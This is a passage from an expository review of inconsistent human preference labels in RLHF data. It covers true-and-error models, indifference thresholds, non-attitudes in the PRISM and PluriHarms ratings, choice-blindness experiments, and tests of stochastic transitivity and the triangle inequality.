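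Even if Cha and colleagues are right about independence, we still wouldn't know whether the reversals are errors. A labeler who always prefers A but makes mistakes 20 percent of the time will produce the same pattern of answers as one who never makes a mistake but wants A on only 80 percent of occasions. Birnbaum's 2011 article includes a numerical example in which a model with one true preference pattern and errors makes exactly the same predictions as a model with several patterns and no errors. Asking one labeler the same question more times can't distinguish noise from a preference that varies at random.

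Repetition does help with groups. Imagine asking the three crowds from the earlier example, each of which gave 60 votes to A and 40 to B, to judge the pair again. On average, their answers would look like this:

| Crowd | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B | Estimated e | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.6 | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 20 prefer A, 80 toss a coin | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
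| 60 prefer A, 40 prefer B | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The two firm camps are now easy to recognize because nobody in them reverses. But the true-and-error model fits all three crowds perfectly. Among the coin-tossers, only 20 percent prefer A and the rest have no preference to misreport, yet the model estimates that 72 percent prefer A, with a 28 percent error rate.

The crowd with an estimated error rate of 0.40 raises a related objection. It is odd to insist that someone who picks B two times out of five truly prefers A and keeps making mistakes. Birnbaum (2020) reports an estimate this high in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, which fitted the model to 100 people's repeated choices among 11 sets of gambles. The highest estimated error rate was 0.41, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.46, and the intervals for two other estimates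 reached 0.50. The model fitted poorly for two of the 11 sets. Participants had also ranked the gambles between the two rounds, which may have changed some of their preferences.

High error rates also make preferences hard to estimate. When the error rate e is exactly one half, each of the four pairs of answers has a probability of 25 percent, whatever p is, so the data contain no information about what people prefer. When e is 0.41, an error of one percentage point in the share of people choosing A shifts the estimate of p by more than five points. An estimated error rate near one half is best treated as a sign that there is no preference left for the model to measure, unless other evidence shows that the labelers had one.

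### Errors with a shared cause

The model also assumes that errors in the two rounds are independent, but they won't be if the same thing causes both. de Langis and colleagues found that people often skip the later parts of the responses they are comparing. Suppose response A ends with a false claim that would make a labeler reject it, but the labeler stops reading before reaching the claim both times. The labeler will choose A twice, and the model will treat this as evidence of a preference for A. If most labelers read the same way, collecting more labels won't correct the mistake.

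*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that labelers' working conditions could have a similar effect, because people under sustained stress may come to favor responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgment and unconditional validation. The paper includes a plan for an audit, but this is still a hypothesis, with no direct evidence yet that it happens to people who compare AI responses. The supporting evidence comes mainly from content moderators, who see a lot of violent and abusive material and often have little mental health support.

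The paper uses invented numbers to show why such a bias would matter. Suppose stress affects a fifth of the labels on a pair and makes labelers 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. If the pair would otherwise have split evenly, the validating response wins 53 percent of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of about 0.12. This advantage would remain even in a large dataset, where independent errors would average out.

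Shared conditions would also make the dataset less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 labelers work in groups of 200, and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1, their labels estimate an average about as precisely as labels from 48 independent labelers.

Self-agreement could miss this kind of bias completely, because a labeler who is equally stressed in both rounds may give the same distorted answer twice. If stress increased between the rounds, more people would switch toward the validating response than away from it, and the true-and-error test could detect the imbalance. The proposed audit similarly checks for drift in labels over a session or over months. Finding no drift after accounting for changes in topics, AI models and instructions would count against the hypothesis.

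Defenders of the error approach can reply that a single error rate for everyone is only its simplest version. A richer model can give different rates to different people and questions, or let the rate depend on which option a person truly prefers. Cha and colleagues argued that versions that let preferences change between blocks would be untestable, but Birnbaum showed that they can be tested with enough repeated questions. Researchers looking for true cycles ask three questions twice each. This gives 64 possible sets of answers, far more than the model's 11 parameters can fit automatically.

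With only one question, though, allowing error rates to differ between labelers makes the results much harder to interpret. Of the 100 labelers from before, 46 chose A twice, 22 chose B twice and 16 switched in each direction. An error rate of 20 percent for everyone implied that 70 percent preferred A. But the same counts also fit a group in which 49 percent prefer A and make errors 10 percent of the time, while 51 percent prefer B and make errors 35 percent of the time. Error rates could easily differ that much if B's main advantage came near the end, where people tend to stop reading. Switches in the two directions balance in both cases, so the test can't tell them apart, even though the majority prefers A in the first case and B in the second.

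Repeating more questions would help separate these possibilities, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes that labelers make every time. To find them, researchers need comparisons whose right answer they already know, such as a pair of responses where they have planted a factual error in the last paragraph of one.

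## When does inconsistency mean indifference or no opinion?

Of the 100 labelers from before, 46 chose A twice, 22 chose B twice and 16 switched in each direction. Under the true-and-error model, 70 of them preferred A. But the same counts could also arise if nobody made mistakes and most of the labelers had no preference and tossed a coin each time. On average, half of the coin-tossers would switch, so 32 switches imply 64 coin-tossers. Of the other 32, about 16 would choose A twice and 16 would choose B twice, which leaves 30 people who really prefer A and 6 who really prefer B.

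### Answering without a preference

People who don't prefer either option in a forced choice may not pick each one half the time, though that is the simplest assumption. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to judge four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

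Labelers with no preference reverse their answers only when whatever breaks the tie changes between occasions, so a consistent answer doesn't prove that a labeler has a preference. For example, a labeler who clicks the right-hand response whenever they have no preference will repeat their answer if the pair comes back in the same order and reverse it if the order has changed. Shuffling the order exposes this habit, but not the habit of picking the longer response. A labeler who breaks ties by length would give the same answer every time, and the reward model would learn to favor length even though the labeler didn't care about it.

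### Differences too small to notice

People can also lack a preference because the options are too similar to tell apart. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), Duncan Luce imagines someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. This person is given 401 cups, ranging from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. They can't taste the difference between neighboring cups and so are indifferent between them, but they still prefer the first cup to the last.

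If indifference meant exactly equal value, this couldn't happen, because a chain of equal values would make the first and last cups equal too. A semiorder allows for it by adding a threshold. In its simplest form, the rule is:

A is preferred to B only if u(A) − u(B) > t

Suppose the smallest difference in value that matters to a labeler is 10, and three drafts of an email are worth 0, 7 and 14 to them. The labeler is indifferent between the first and second drafts and between the second and third, but prefers the third to the first. A developer who took each tie to mean equal value would give all three drafts the same reward and miss that preference.

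A strict threshold is probably unrealistic. Someone lifting Birnbaum's two gold coins might say the coins feel the same, but would usually pick the heavier one if made to choose. Forced choices can therefore reveal slight preferences that a "tie" button would hide. This is a reason to use them, but only if those preferences depend on the quality of the response and not its position on the screen.

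### The small-improvement test

Slightly improving one of two equally good options should settle the choice between them, but it should not settle a choice between incomparable options, such as the blunt and gentle replies to a grieving person. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested a version of this test for indifference in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), in which a small bonus is added to one option. Philosophers, notably Joseph Raz, later used the test to identify incomparability.

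Luce's threshold complicates this reasoning because it can produce exactly the same pattern as incomparability, even when all the options lie on a single scale. Suppose the threshold is 10 and B is worth 6 more than A, so the labeler is indifferent between them. If A improves by 12, the labeler prefers the new A to the old one. But the new A is only 6 better than B, so the labeler still has no preference between those two.

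Suppose a labeler can miss differences in quality of up to t. Two options that seem equal to them then differ by at most t, so improving one by more than 2t always makes it noticeably better than the other. If the labeler still can't choose, that is much stronger evidence that they find the options incomparable. They may also be clicking without reading, so the test should check that they reliably pick the improved option over its original version. Each comparison should also be repeated several times, because people make errors. This wouldn't be very expensive for AI responses, since a language model can write slightly better versions of a reply on request.

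The same reasoning works without changing any option. If someone is indifferent between A and B, a third option that clearly beats A should also beat B. Without a requirement like this, indifference can explain any inconsistency. *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) quotes Davidson and Marschak's (1959) warning that treating every inconsistency as indifference "would probably make indifference all-pervasive."

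Dohmen and Gerasimou applied this idea to the choices of 308 people in Britain and Germany. Participants chose from 15 small sets of gambles, five times each, and could put off a choice at a small expected cost. For each person, the researchers looked for a single ranking, with ties allowed, that fit all 75 decisions. They found one for about a quarter of the participants. About half of those rankings contained at least one tie between different gambles, so indifference can account for every reversal by roughly one person in eight.

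Indifference can't account for everyone's inconsistency. In the last round, 57.5 percent of participants made choices that fit a ranking without ties, nearly twice as many as in the first, although they had received no feedback. Practice shouldn't make someone less indifferent. A more natural explanation is that some early reversals were mistakes or came from preferences that people were still working out, although practice could also lead an indifferent person to settle into a habit.

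Participants in Dohmen and Gerasimou's study seldom put off choosing, and did so mainly when the gambles were complicated or neither was obviously better. The study had no comparison group who had to choose, but Dohmen and Gerasimou cite three earlier studies in which free choices were significantly more consistent than forced ones. Making people choose when they would rather not seems to create some inconsistency, at least with the options in those experiments.

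### Switching on purpose

People sometimes knowingly give different answers to the same question. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva repeated some questions about gambles far apart, as earlier experiments had done. They asked other questions several times in a row, after telling participants that the questions would repeat. According to Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* (2026), 90 percent of participants changed their answer at least once when the repeats were far apart, and 71 percent did so when they were consecutive.

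People are unlikely to forget an answer they gave a moment ago, and their tastes don't usually change that fast. A few may have clicked the wrong gamble, but most of the 71 percent who switched were probably willing to choose either one. Someone who is indifferent loses nothing by switching. Someone who is torn may not want to rely entirely on one gamble, and others may prefer a mixture of the two to either one alone.

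Labelers have less reason to vary their answers as a hedge, because no prize depends on which response they pick. They might still vary them to express a view that the form doesn't let them record. For example, a labeler who sees the same pair three times in a row and thinks A is only slightly better could reasonably vote for A twice and B once.

Adeney tried to separate the explanations for mixing in an experiment with 900 people. In the version with the fullest results, 300 people used a slider to divide the weight between two gambles. A setting of 7 out of 10 gave the first gamble 70 percent of the weight. Participants could also skip the question and accept a mixture they hadn't seen. Later, they divided the weight again, between one of the original gambles and the mixture they had made.

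The explanations predict different responses to the second question. A person who wanted the mixture for its own sake should now put all the weight on it. A person with a noisy preference for the first gamble should favor that gamble over the mixture, since the mixture contains some of the other gamble. Adeney expected people with no preference to skip both questions.

About half of the answers put all the weight on one gamble from the start. Among the rest, 14.8 percent fit a real preference for mixing, fewer than the 18.2 percent that random slider settings would produce. A noisy preference fit 75.7 percent. People skipped only 8.7 percent of the initial questions. Adeney concludes that people mix mainly because of noise, and that a lack of preference explains little.

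The evidence against a taste for mixing is stronger than the evidence against indifference. Random settings would fit the noisy-preference pattern 59.6 percent of the time, or 68.5 percent given the settings people used in the first part. The calculation gives those rates only if an even split in the first part counts as a fit whatever the person does next. The rates imply that about 31 percent of the mixtures were even splits, which an indifferent person might choose. About 65 percent of the other mixtures fit the pattern, compared with 55 percent by chance.

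Skipping is also a poor measure of having no preference. Adeney acknowledges that it probably undercounts such cases, because people tend to prefer answering a question to skipping it, and many dislike accepting something they haven't seen. Even experiments designed to separate incomplete preferences from a taste for randomizing have trouble doing so. In an earlier experiment by Cettolin and Riedl (2019), about 16 percent of participants behaved in a way that fit both.

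### Do people without opinions answer anyway?

Political scientists have argued about a similar problem since the 1960s. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse studied Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers to several questions correlated only weakly from one interview to the next. Answers four years apart were about as alike as answers two years apart, whereas gradual changes of mind would have made them less alike.

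Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on these questions and answered more or less at random, while others held firm views. This division fit the answers almost perfectly on one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power. The figure of 64 coin-tossers among the 100 labelers comes from assuming the same division.

Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions could produce the same instability in people who did have opinions. Three interviews make it possible to estimate how much of the instability comes from unreliable answers. Let R be the reliability of the question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in opinion. Let S₁₂ and S₂₃ be the correlations between people's true opinions in successive interviews. If R stays the same and later changes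 of opinion don't depend on earlier ones, the correlations between answers are:

r₁₂ = R × S₁₂

r₂₃ = R × S₂₃

r₁₃ = R × S₁₂ × S₂₃

So R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃. If all three correlations between answers are 0.4, then R is 0.4 and both stabilities are 1, which means that everyone's opinion stayed the same and the question measured it badly. When Achen made this kind of correction to Converse's data, opinions looked far more stable. Education and interest in politics also explained little of the unreliability, which counts against the view that it came mainly from uninformed people with no opinion to report.

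But Achen's method assumes that everyone has a true opinion. It treats someone who answers at random as having a moderate opinion and a large error, much as fitting the true-and-error model to coin-tossers produced apparent preferences. A high estimate of stability therefore can't prove that the opinions exist. The political scientist John Zaller (1992) offered a third view, summarized by Ghafouri and colleagues, that people hold many, often conflicting, considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind.

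The dispute matters for labeling because the remedies differ. If the question is vague, the developer should rewrite it. If labelers have no opinion, the developer could let them say so, but this may not help. In survey experiments, Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2002) found that "no opinion" options mostly attracted people putting in little effort, and that leaving the options out didn't make answers less consistent over time.

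### Repeated scores in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that non-attitudes are common in RLHF data too. Their main evidence comes from PRISM, the dataset that includes the greeting one person scored 10, 50 and 100. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models and score each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect." The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see.

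Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of scores that the same person had given on very similar prompts. They found 683 pairs, and in 136 (20 percent) the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical prompts and responses. In the other 71, people may have given different scores because the responses were different.

The paper's appendix gives a much higher rate for a wider pool. With the same similarity cutoff, scores differ by 15 points or more in 55 percent of 43,933 pairs. Most of these pairs are probably different responses to the same prompt. The paper also claims that the typical PRISM participant scored more than half of their similar pairs inconsistently. That is close to the 55 percent and hard to reconcile with the 20 percent, so the claim may well be based on the wider pool.

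The researchers looked most closely at the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. Scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted them into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts and real opinions that hadn't settled yet. People form constructed preferences on the spot from whatever stands out. Measurement artifacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the user's words, come from confusion or inattention.

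| Content of the exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Artifact | Unsettled opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of taste or judgment | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

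Non-attitudes make up 57 percent of the 44 cases, but every case was included because its scores differed by 15 points or more. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. It is also weak evidence about exact repeats in general, many of which may have received nearly the same score twice. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that this selection prevents them from estimating how often consistent scores lack a real preference behind them.

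The neat pattern in the table partly results from how the researchers sorted the cases. They judged whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, decided that nobody could about a greeting, and so classified every inconsistent greeting as a non-attitude. The strong link between content and type therefore mostly follows from their reasoning, although they regard it as support for their categories. They also admit that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

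Some of the "occasions" may not have been separate. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two replies from the same model side by side, and a model can easily give the same short reply twice. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) counts 25 opening screens in PRISM on which two versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, gave identical replies. In one of the 44 cases, the reply answers a thank-you and mentions the user's questions about investing. Both copies were probably on one screen, since it seems unlikely that the same person received that exact reply in two conversations weeks or even hours apart.

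That person scored the two copies 100 and 50. According to Kirk and colleagues, a slider that nobody moves records a score of 50, and PRISM scores cluster there. So the participant may have dragged one slider to the top and left the other untouched. Other examples in the paper include a 50 too, such as the greeting and a request for a story that one person scored 100 and 50. Ghafouri and colleagues could check this by looking at which screens the scores came from and counting how many of the 44 cases contain a score of exactly 50.

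Even a real change in someone's scores may not change their choice. Kirk and colleagues accept that scoring is more demanding than ranking and adds some within-person noise. Someone might score two responses 90 and 70 in a generous mood, then 70 and 50 the next day, and prefer the first both times. The scores of 87 and 54 for the reply about Kanye would reverse a choice only if the alternative's score fell between them. The PRISM cases are good evidence that people use sliders erratically, but much weaker evidence that they have no preferences between responses.

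### Harm ratings in PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues also analyzed *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so they looked for prompts that asked for nearly the same thing in different words, and judged three pairs to be equivalent. In 16.7 percent of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximize its power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

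A difference of 100 points between those two prompts is hard to defend. But the first prompt averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7, which suggests that many people read "maximize power output" as closer to ordinary engineering. On two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, only 5 percent of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

The paper's most striking results use a different measure, the inconsistency ratio. The researchers calculated the variance of each person's ratings across all prompts on one theme, such as child harm or privacy, then divided it by the variance of equally large random sets of the same person's ratings. People with above-median ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistent raters are more permissive, and that inconsistency therefore biases the data in one direction.

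But this ratio doesn't measure whether people would repeat their ratings. Li and colleagues wrote prompts that ranged from benign to clearly harmful, so careful raters should give different ratings to prompts on the same theme. A strict rater might score five prompts about child safety 95, 96, 98, 99 and 100, while a lenient one scores them 50, 65, 80, 90 and 100. Both rank the prompts in the same order, and both might give the same ratings next week. If random sets of their ratings have a variance of 900, the strict rater's ratio is less than 0.01 and the lenient rater's is 0.35.

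The strict rater looks more consistent because ratings near the top of the scale have little room to vary. The variance of someone's ratings on a theme can reach 2,500 if their average is 50, but only 900 if it is 90. Dividing by the person's own variance corrects for people who use a narrow range throughout, but not for people who rate everything on one theme near 100 and use the full range elsewhere. So at least part of the 13-point difference could arise even if everyone were perfectly consistent.

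The paper also reports that removing the most inconsistent raters changes whether the majority calls a prompt harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. This figure seems to add two results from the appendix, which compares simulated panels of five people. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of low-ratio raters changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts and panels of high-ratio raters changed it on 11, which adds up to 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent. Removing the high-ratio raters alone changed only the 17, or about 11 percent.

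Some labels are bound to change when stricter people do the rating, especially since Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts. Removing raters at random would change some labels too. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this ratio would improve a reward model. It could make the model worse by discarding people who see differences between prompts and keeping those who rate every prompt on a theme alike.

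They also found that age, education, politics and other personal traits predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio, which depended more on the theme than on the person. They take this as evidence that a few bad raters aren't to blame. Achen drew a similar conclusion about surveys and blamed the questions. In this study, though, the themes also differ in how varied their prompts are.

### Failing to notice a swapped choice

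Wu's study tests whether people recognize their own choices. It adapts an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005), who asked people which of two faces they found more attractive and then secretly swapped the photographs. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and often gave confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

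In Wu's version, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed only the chosen response and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that said the person had selected it. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91 percent unreported (95 percent confidence interval 86 to 94 percent), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

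Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences while answering. But to notice that their choice was swapped, people need memory as well as a preference. A person can have a good reason for preferring one of two unfamiliar paragraphs and forget a moment later which one it was, especially when the page no longer shows the other. Someone who picked at random could also notice the swap if they remembered the text.

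Some people may also have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. Wu reports that 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of them, and that nine people described the trick in a questionnaire afterward although they hadn't objected to any of their four swaps. People doing an online job can easily assume that the website has made a mistake and carry on.

Participants' written reasons are more revealing than the detection rate. For 69 of the 182 unreported swaps (38 percent), the reason fit the response the person had originally chosen, not the one on the screen, so the original choice had clearly still influenced what the person wrote. Another 42 reasons fit the swapped response, and the remaining 71 were too vague to classify (for example, "Good response. I like it."). Language models did most of this sorting, with some manual checking.

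In 42 cases, counting each combination of participant and response pair as one case, someone praised the response they had just rejected, which suggests that stated reasons are unreliable. One participant had preferred an explanation of how Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. After the swap, the same person praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. People who invent a reason for a choice they didn't make may still have had a reason for their real choice, but asking labelers to explain themselves is a poor way to find out.

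Another of Wu's results fits weak preferences better. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The two options in many pairs may have been about equally appealing, though differences in taste or mistakes by the participants or the original labelers could also explain the low agreement.

The swaps themselves wouldn't spoil ordinary training data, because a normal labeling site records the first click without swapping anything. Wu separately trained reward models on deliberately flipped labels, but that experiment doesn't show whether the participants' own choices were stable. Testing this would require showing people the same pairs again some days later and comparing the self-agreement of those who noticed swaps with that of those who didn't. The repeated pairs should be ones that weren't swapped, because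 earlier experiments found that false feedback about a choice can change later choices. Wu leaves retesting to future work.

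## Can cyclic choices come from consistent preferences?

A labeler who prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A has made three choices that no set of rewards can fit. Choices collected over days or weeks can form such a cycle even when the labeler ranks the responses consistently each time, because the ranking may have changed between choices. Decision scientists have argued for more than fifty years about whether anyone's preferences are really cyclic.

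### Tversky's five gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce cycles on purpose. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles in which the prize falls as the chance of winning rises:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
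| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The discs for a and b look almost the same, so Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference and take the bigger prize. But the discs for a and e look clearly different, so the same people might take e for its better odds. Anyone who chose this way would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

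The rule behind this pattern applies Luce's idea of a threshold to one quality and uses another to break ties, and a labeler could easily follow it. Suppose three responses score 2, 3 and 4 for accuracy and 6, 4 and 2 for clarity, and the labeler puts accuracy first but ignores one-point differences. The first response beats the second and the second beats the third on clarity, but the third beats the first on accuracy.

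Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose choices showed signs of the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student judged all ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. One student chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, yet chose e over a 85 percent of the time. Another reported choosing by the prize when the gambles were close and by the odds when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make the choices intransitive, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

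No student chose the same way all 20 times on every pair, so Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. He then tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A is chosen over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, A is chosen over C at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated it, five of them significantly by Tversky's calculation. Iverson and Falmagne (1985) later showed that this calculation compared the test statistic with the wrong distribution, and that only one student's violation was significant under the right one.

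### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Weak stochastic transitivity is the mildest of three conditions set out in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020). All three apply when A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, and they differ in how often A must then beat C. The last column of the table gives the required rate for someone who chooses A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time.

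| Condition | How often A must beat C | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least half the time | At least 50% |
| Moderate | At least as often as the smaller of the other two rates | At least 60% |
| Strong | At least as often as the larger of the other two rates | At least 80% |
| Bradley–Terry | The odds of the other two choices, multiplied | Exactly 86% |

The Bradley–Terry model implies all three conditions because reward gaps add up. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If neither is negative, the total is at least as large as either one, so A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. The model also fixes the exact rate. In the example, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for A over B and 4 to 1 for B over C, so they must be 6 to 1 for A over C. No set of rewards can therefore make the model fit the choices of someone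 who violates the weak condition.

### The adviser who always picks the nearest place

Violating weak stochastic transitivity doesn't prove that a person's preferences are cyclic. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) explains why with the example of Jim, a student who meets his adviser three times a week. Each time, Jim lets the adviser choose between two of three places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). Over many weeks, the adviser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each on 20 of 30 occasions.

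Jim starts to doubt that his adviser is rational. But she has simply been picking whichever place is nearer, and she teaches in a different building each day:

| Day | Places from nearest to farthest | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |

Each row is consistent, and the cycle appears only when Jim adds up the columns. The same could happen with a labeler who cares most about accuracy in one session, tone in another and brevity in a third. If those priorities produce rankings of three responses that rotate as they do across the days of the week, the labeler's overall choices will form a cycle even though each choice follows a ranking.

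It could also happen with three labelers who each hold one of the rankings and never change their minds. Two of the three would prefer A to B, two would prefer B to C, and two would prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785 as a problem with majority voting. So a cycle in a pooled dataset is no evidence that any labeler has cyclic preferences.

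### The triangle inequality

The adviser's choices fit a mixture model, in which each choice follows one of several rankings, drawn with certain probabilities. Such a model can explain many patterns of choice, but not all. Another student, Bob, has an adviser who picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C 70 percent of the time. No mixture of rankings can produce these rates, even though they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, since all three are above one half.

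To see why, consider when Bob's adviser could rank C above A. Anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. So on any occasion when C ranks above A, either B ranks above A, which happens 10 percent of the time, or C ranks above B, which also happens 10 percent of the time. Together these cover at most 20 percent of occasions, so A must beat C at least 80 percent of the time. The same argument with any rates gives

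P(A over C) ≥ 1 − P(B over A) − P(C over B)

Replacing P(B over A) with 1 − P(A over B), doing the same for C and B, and rearranging gives the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For Bob's adviser the left side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. For Jim's it is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly at the limit. If someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A at the same rate p, the inequality becomes 3p ≤ 2. A mixture of rankings can therefore explain such a cycle if p is at most two thirds, but not if p is 75 percent.

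The triangle inequality is harder to satisfy than weak stochastic transitivity. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion article by the same three researchers, calculates how much of the space of possible choice rates each condition allows. With three options, weak stochastic transitivity allows three quarters of the space and the triangle inequality allows two thirds. With five options, the figures are about 12 percent and 5 percent. With up to five options, any rates that satisfy every triangle inequality can come from a mixture of rankings. With six or more, further conditions apply, and with eight options there are at least 488 million of them.

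Moderate stochastic transitivity guarantees the triangle inequality, so the Bradley–Terry model satisfies it. The reverse isn't true. Jim's adviser satisfies the inequality and always knows what she wants, but no set of Bradley–Terry rewards can represent her.

A person who breaks the inequality may still have consistent preferences. Bob's adviser could always rank the places A, B, C but choose wrongly 10 percent of the time between A and B, 10 percent between B and C, and 30 percent between A and C. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives a similar example with error rates of 5, 5 and 25 percent. It would be odd to make the most mistakes on the pair furthest apart in value, but it could happen if A and C were unlike each other and hard to compare.

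### How often people break the inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the inequality to Tversky's data. Six of his eight students violated it at least once, but only one did so significantly. That student chose a over d 60 percent of the time and d over e every time, so any mixture of rankings would require choosing a over e at least 60 percent of the time. The student did so only 25 percent of the time. One significant result in eight isn't much, especially since Tversky had picked these students from a group of 18 for their apparent tendency to cycle.

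Regenwetter and colleagues then checked 107 datasets from other studies, in which many people had each judged the pairs. Twelve broke the inequality, four of them significantly, about what chance would produce. Such pooled data can be poor evidence about any one person, as the Condorcet paradox shows, so the researchers also ran a new experiment.

They recruited 18 students without screening them and had each judge three sets of five gambles. One set updated Tversky's prizes to modern dollars, another had gambles with equal average payoffs, and the third offered prizes such as movie rentals and sandwiches. Every pair appeared 20 times. With 18 students and three sets of gambles, there were 54 sets of choices to test. According to the article's table, 36 satisfied every triangle inequality outright, though the text gives 23. Only two of the 54 violated the inequality significantly, both from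 the same person. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce two or three such results even if everyone's preferences were consistent.

Most of these people's choices can be explained without the adviser's excuse, because weak stochastic transitivity fit nearly as well. In the companion article's tests of both conditions on the same 54 sets of choices, 34 sets satisfied both outright, and only three significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. The experiment is therefore good evidence that consistent preferences can explain the choices, though it only weakly supports the idea that people switch between rankings in the way that produces a cycle.

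Counting cycles would have been misleading. The researchers sorted each person's answers into 20 rounds, with one answer per pair in each round, and counted the cycles among three gambles. Each set of choices had 200 chances for a cycle. The two sets that broke the inequality significantly contained 29 and 46 cycles, but 12 of the others contained more than 29, and the highest count was 55. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would produce about 50, since two of the eight possible combinations of answers to three questions are cycles. Frequent cycles may therefore mean only that a labeler has no preference, especially when the form doesn't let them say so. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober later let people declare ties in an experiment, and a mixture of consistent rankings with ties fit those choices too.

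The test could have missed real cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of choice rates drawn at random from those that break the inequality, and the test detected 77 percent of them. But rates drawn at random probably break the inequality by more than a real person's would. Birnbaum points to one of the 18 participants, who chose a over b 90 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent and c over d 80 percent. If we apply the inequality twice, this person should have chosen a over d at least 55 percent of the time, but did so only 20 percent. The test still didn't reject a mixture of rankings for this person (p = 0.09).

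The same participant completed this cycle in 12 of the 20 rounds. If each answer were an independent draw from a mixture of rankings, the cycle would appear in at most 32 percent of rounds, and the chance of seeing it 12 or more times would be at most 0.8 percent. Birnbaum is cautious about this result because there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five, which gave five chances to find something unusual. The result does show that 20 answers per pair aren't always enough to detect even a large departure from the inequality.

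### Two people with the same choice rates

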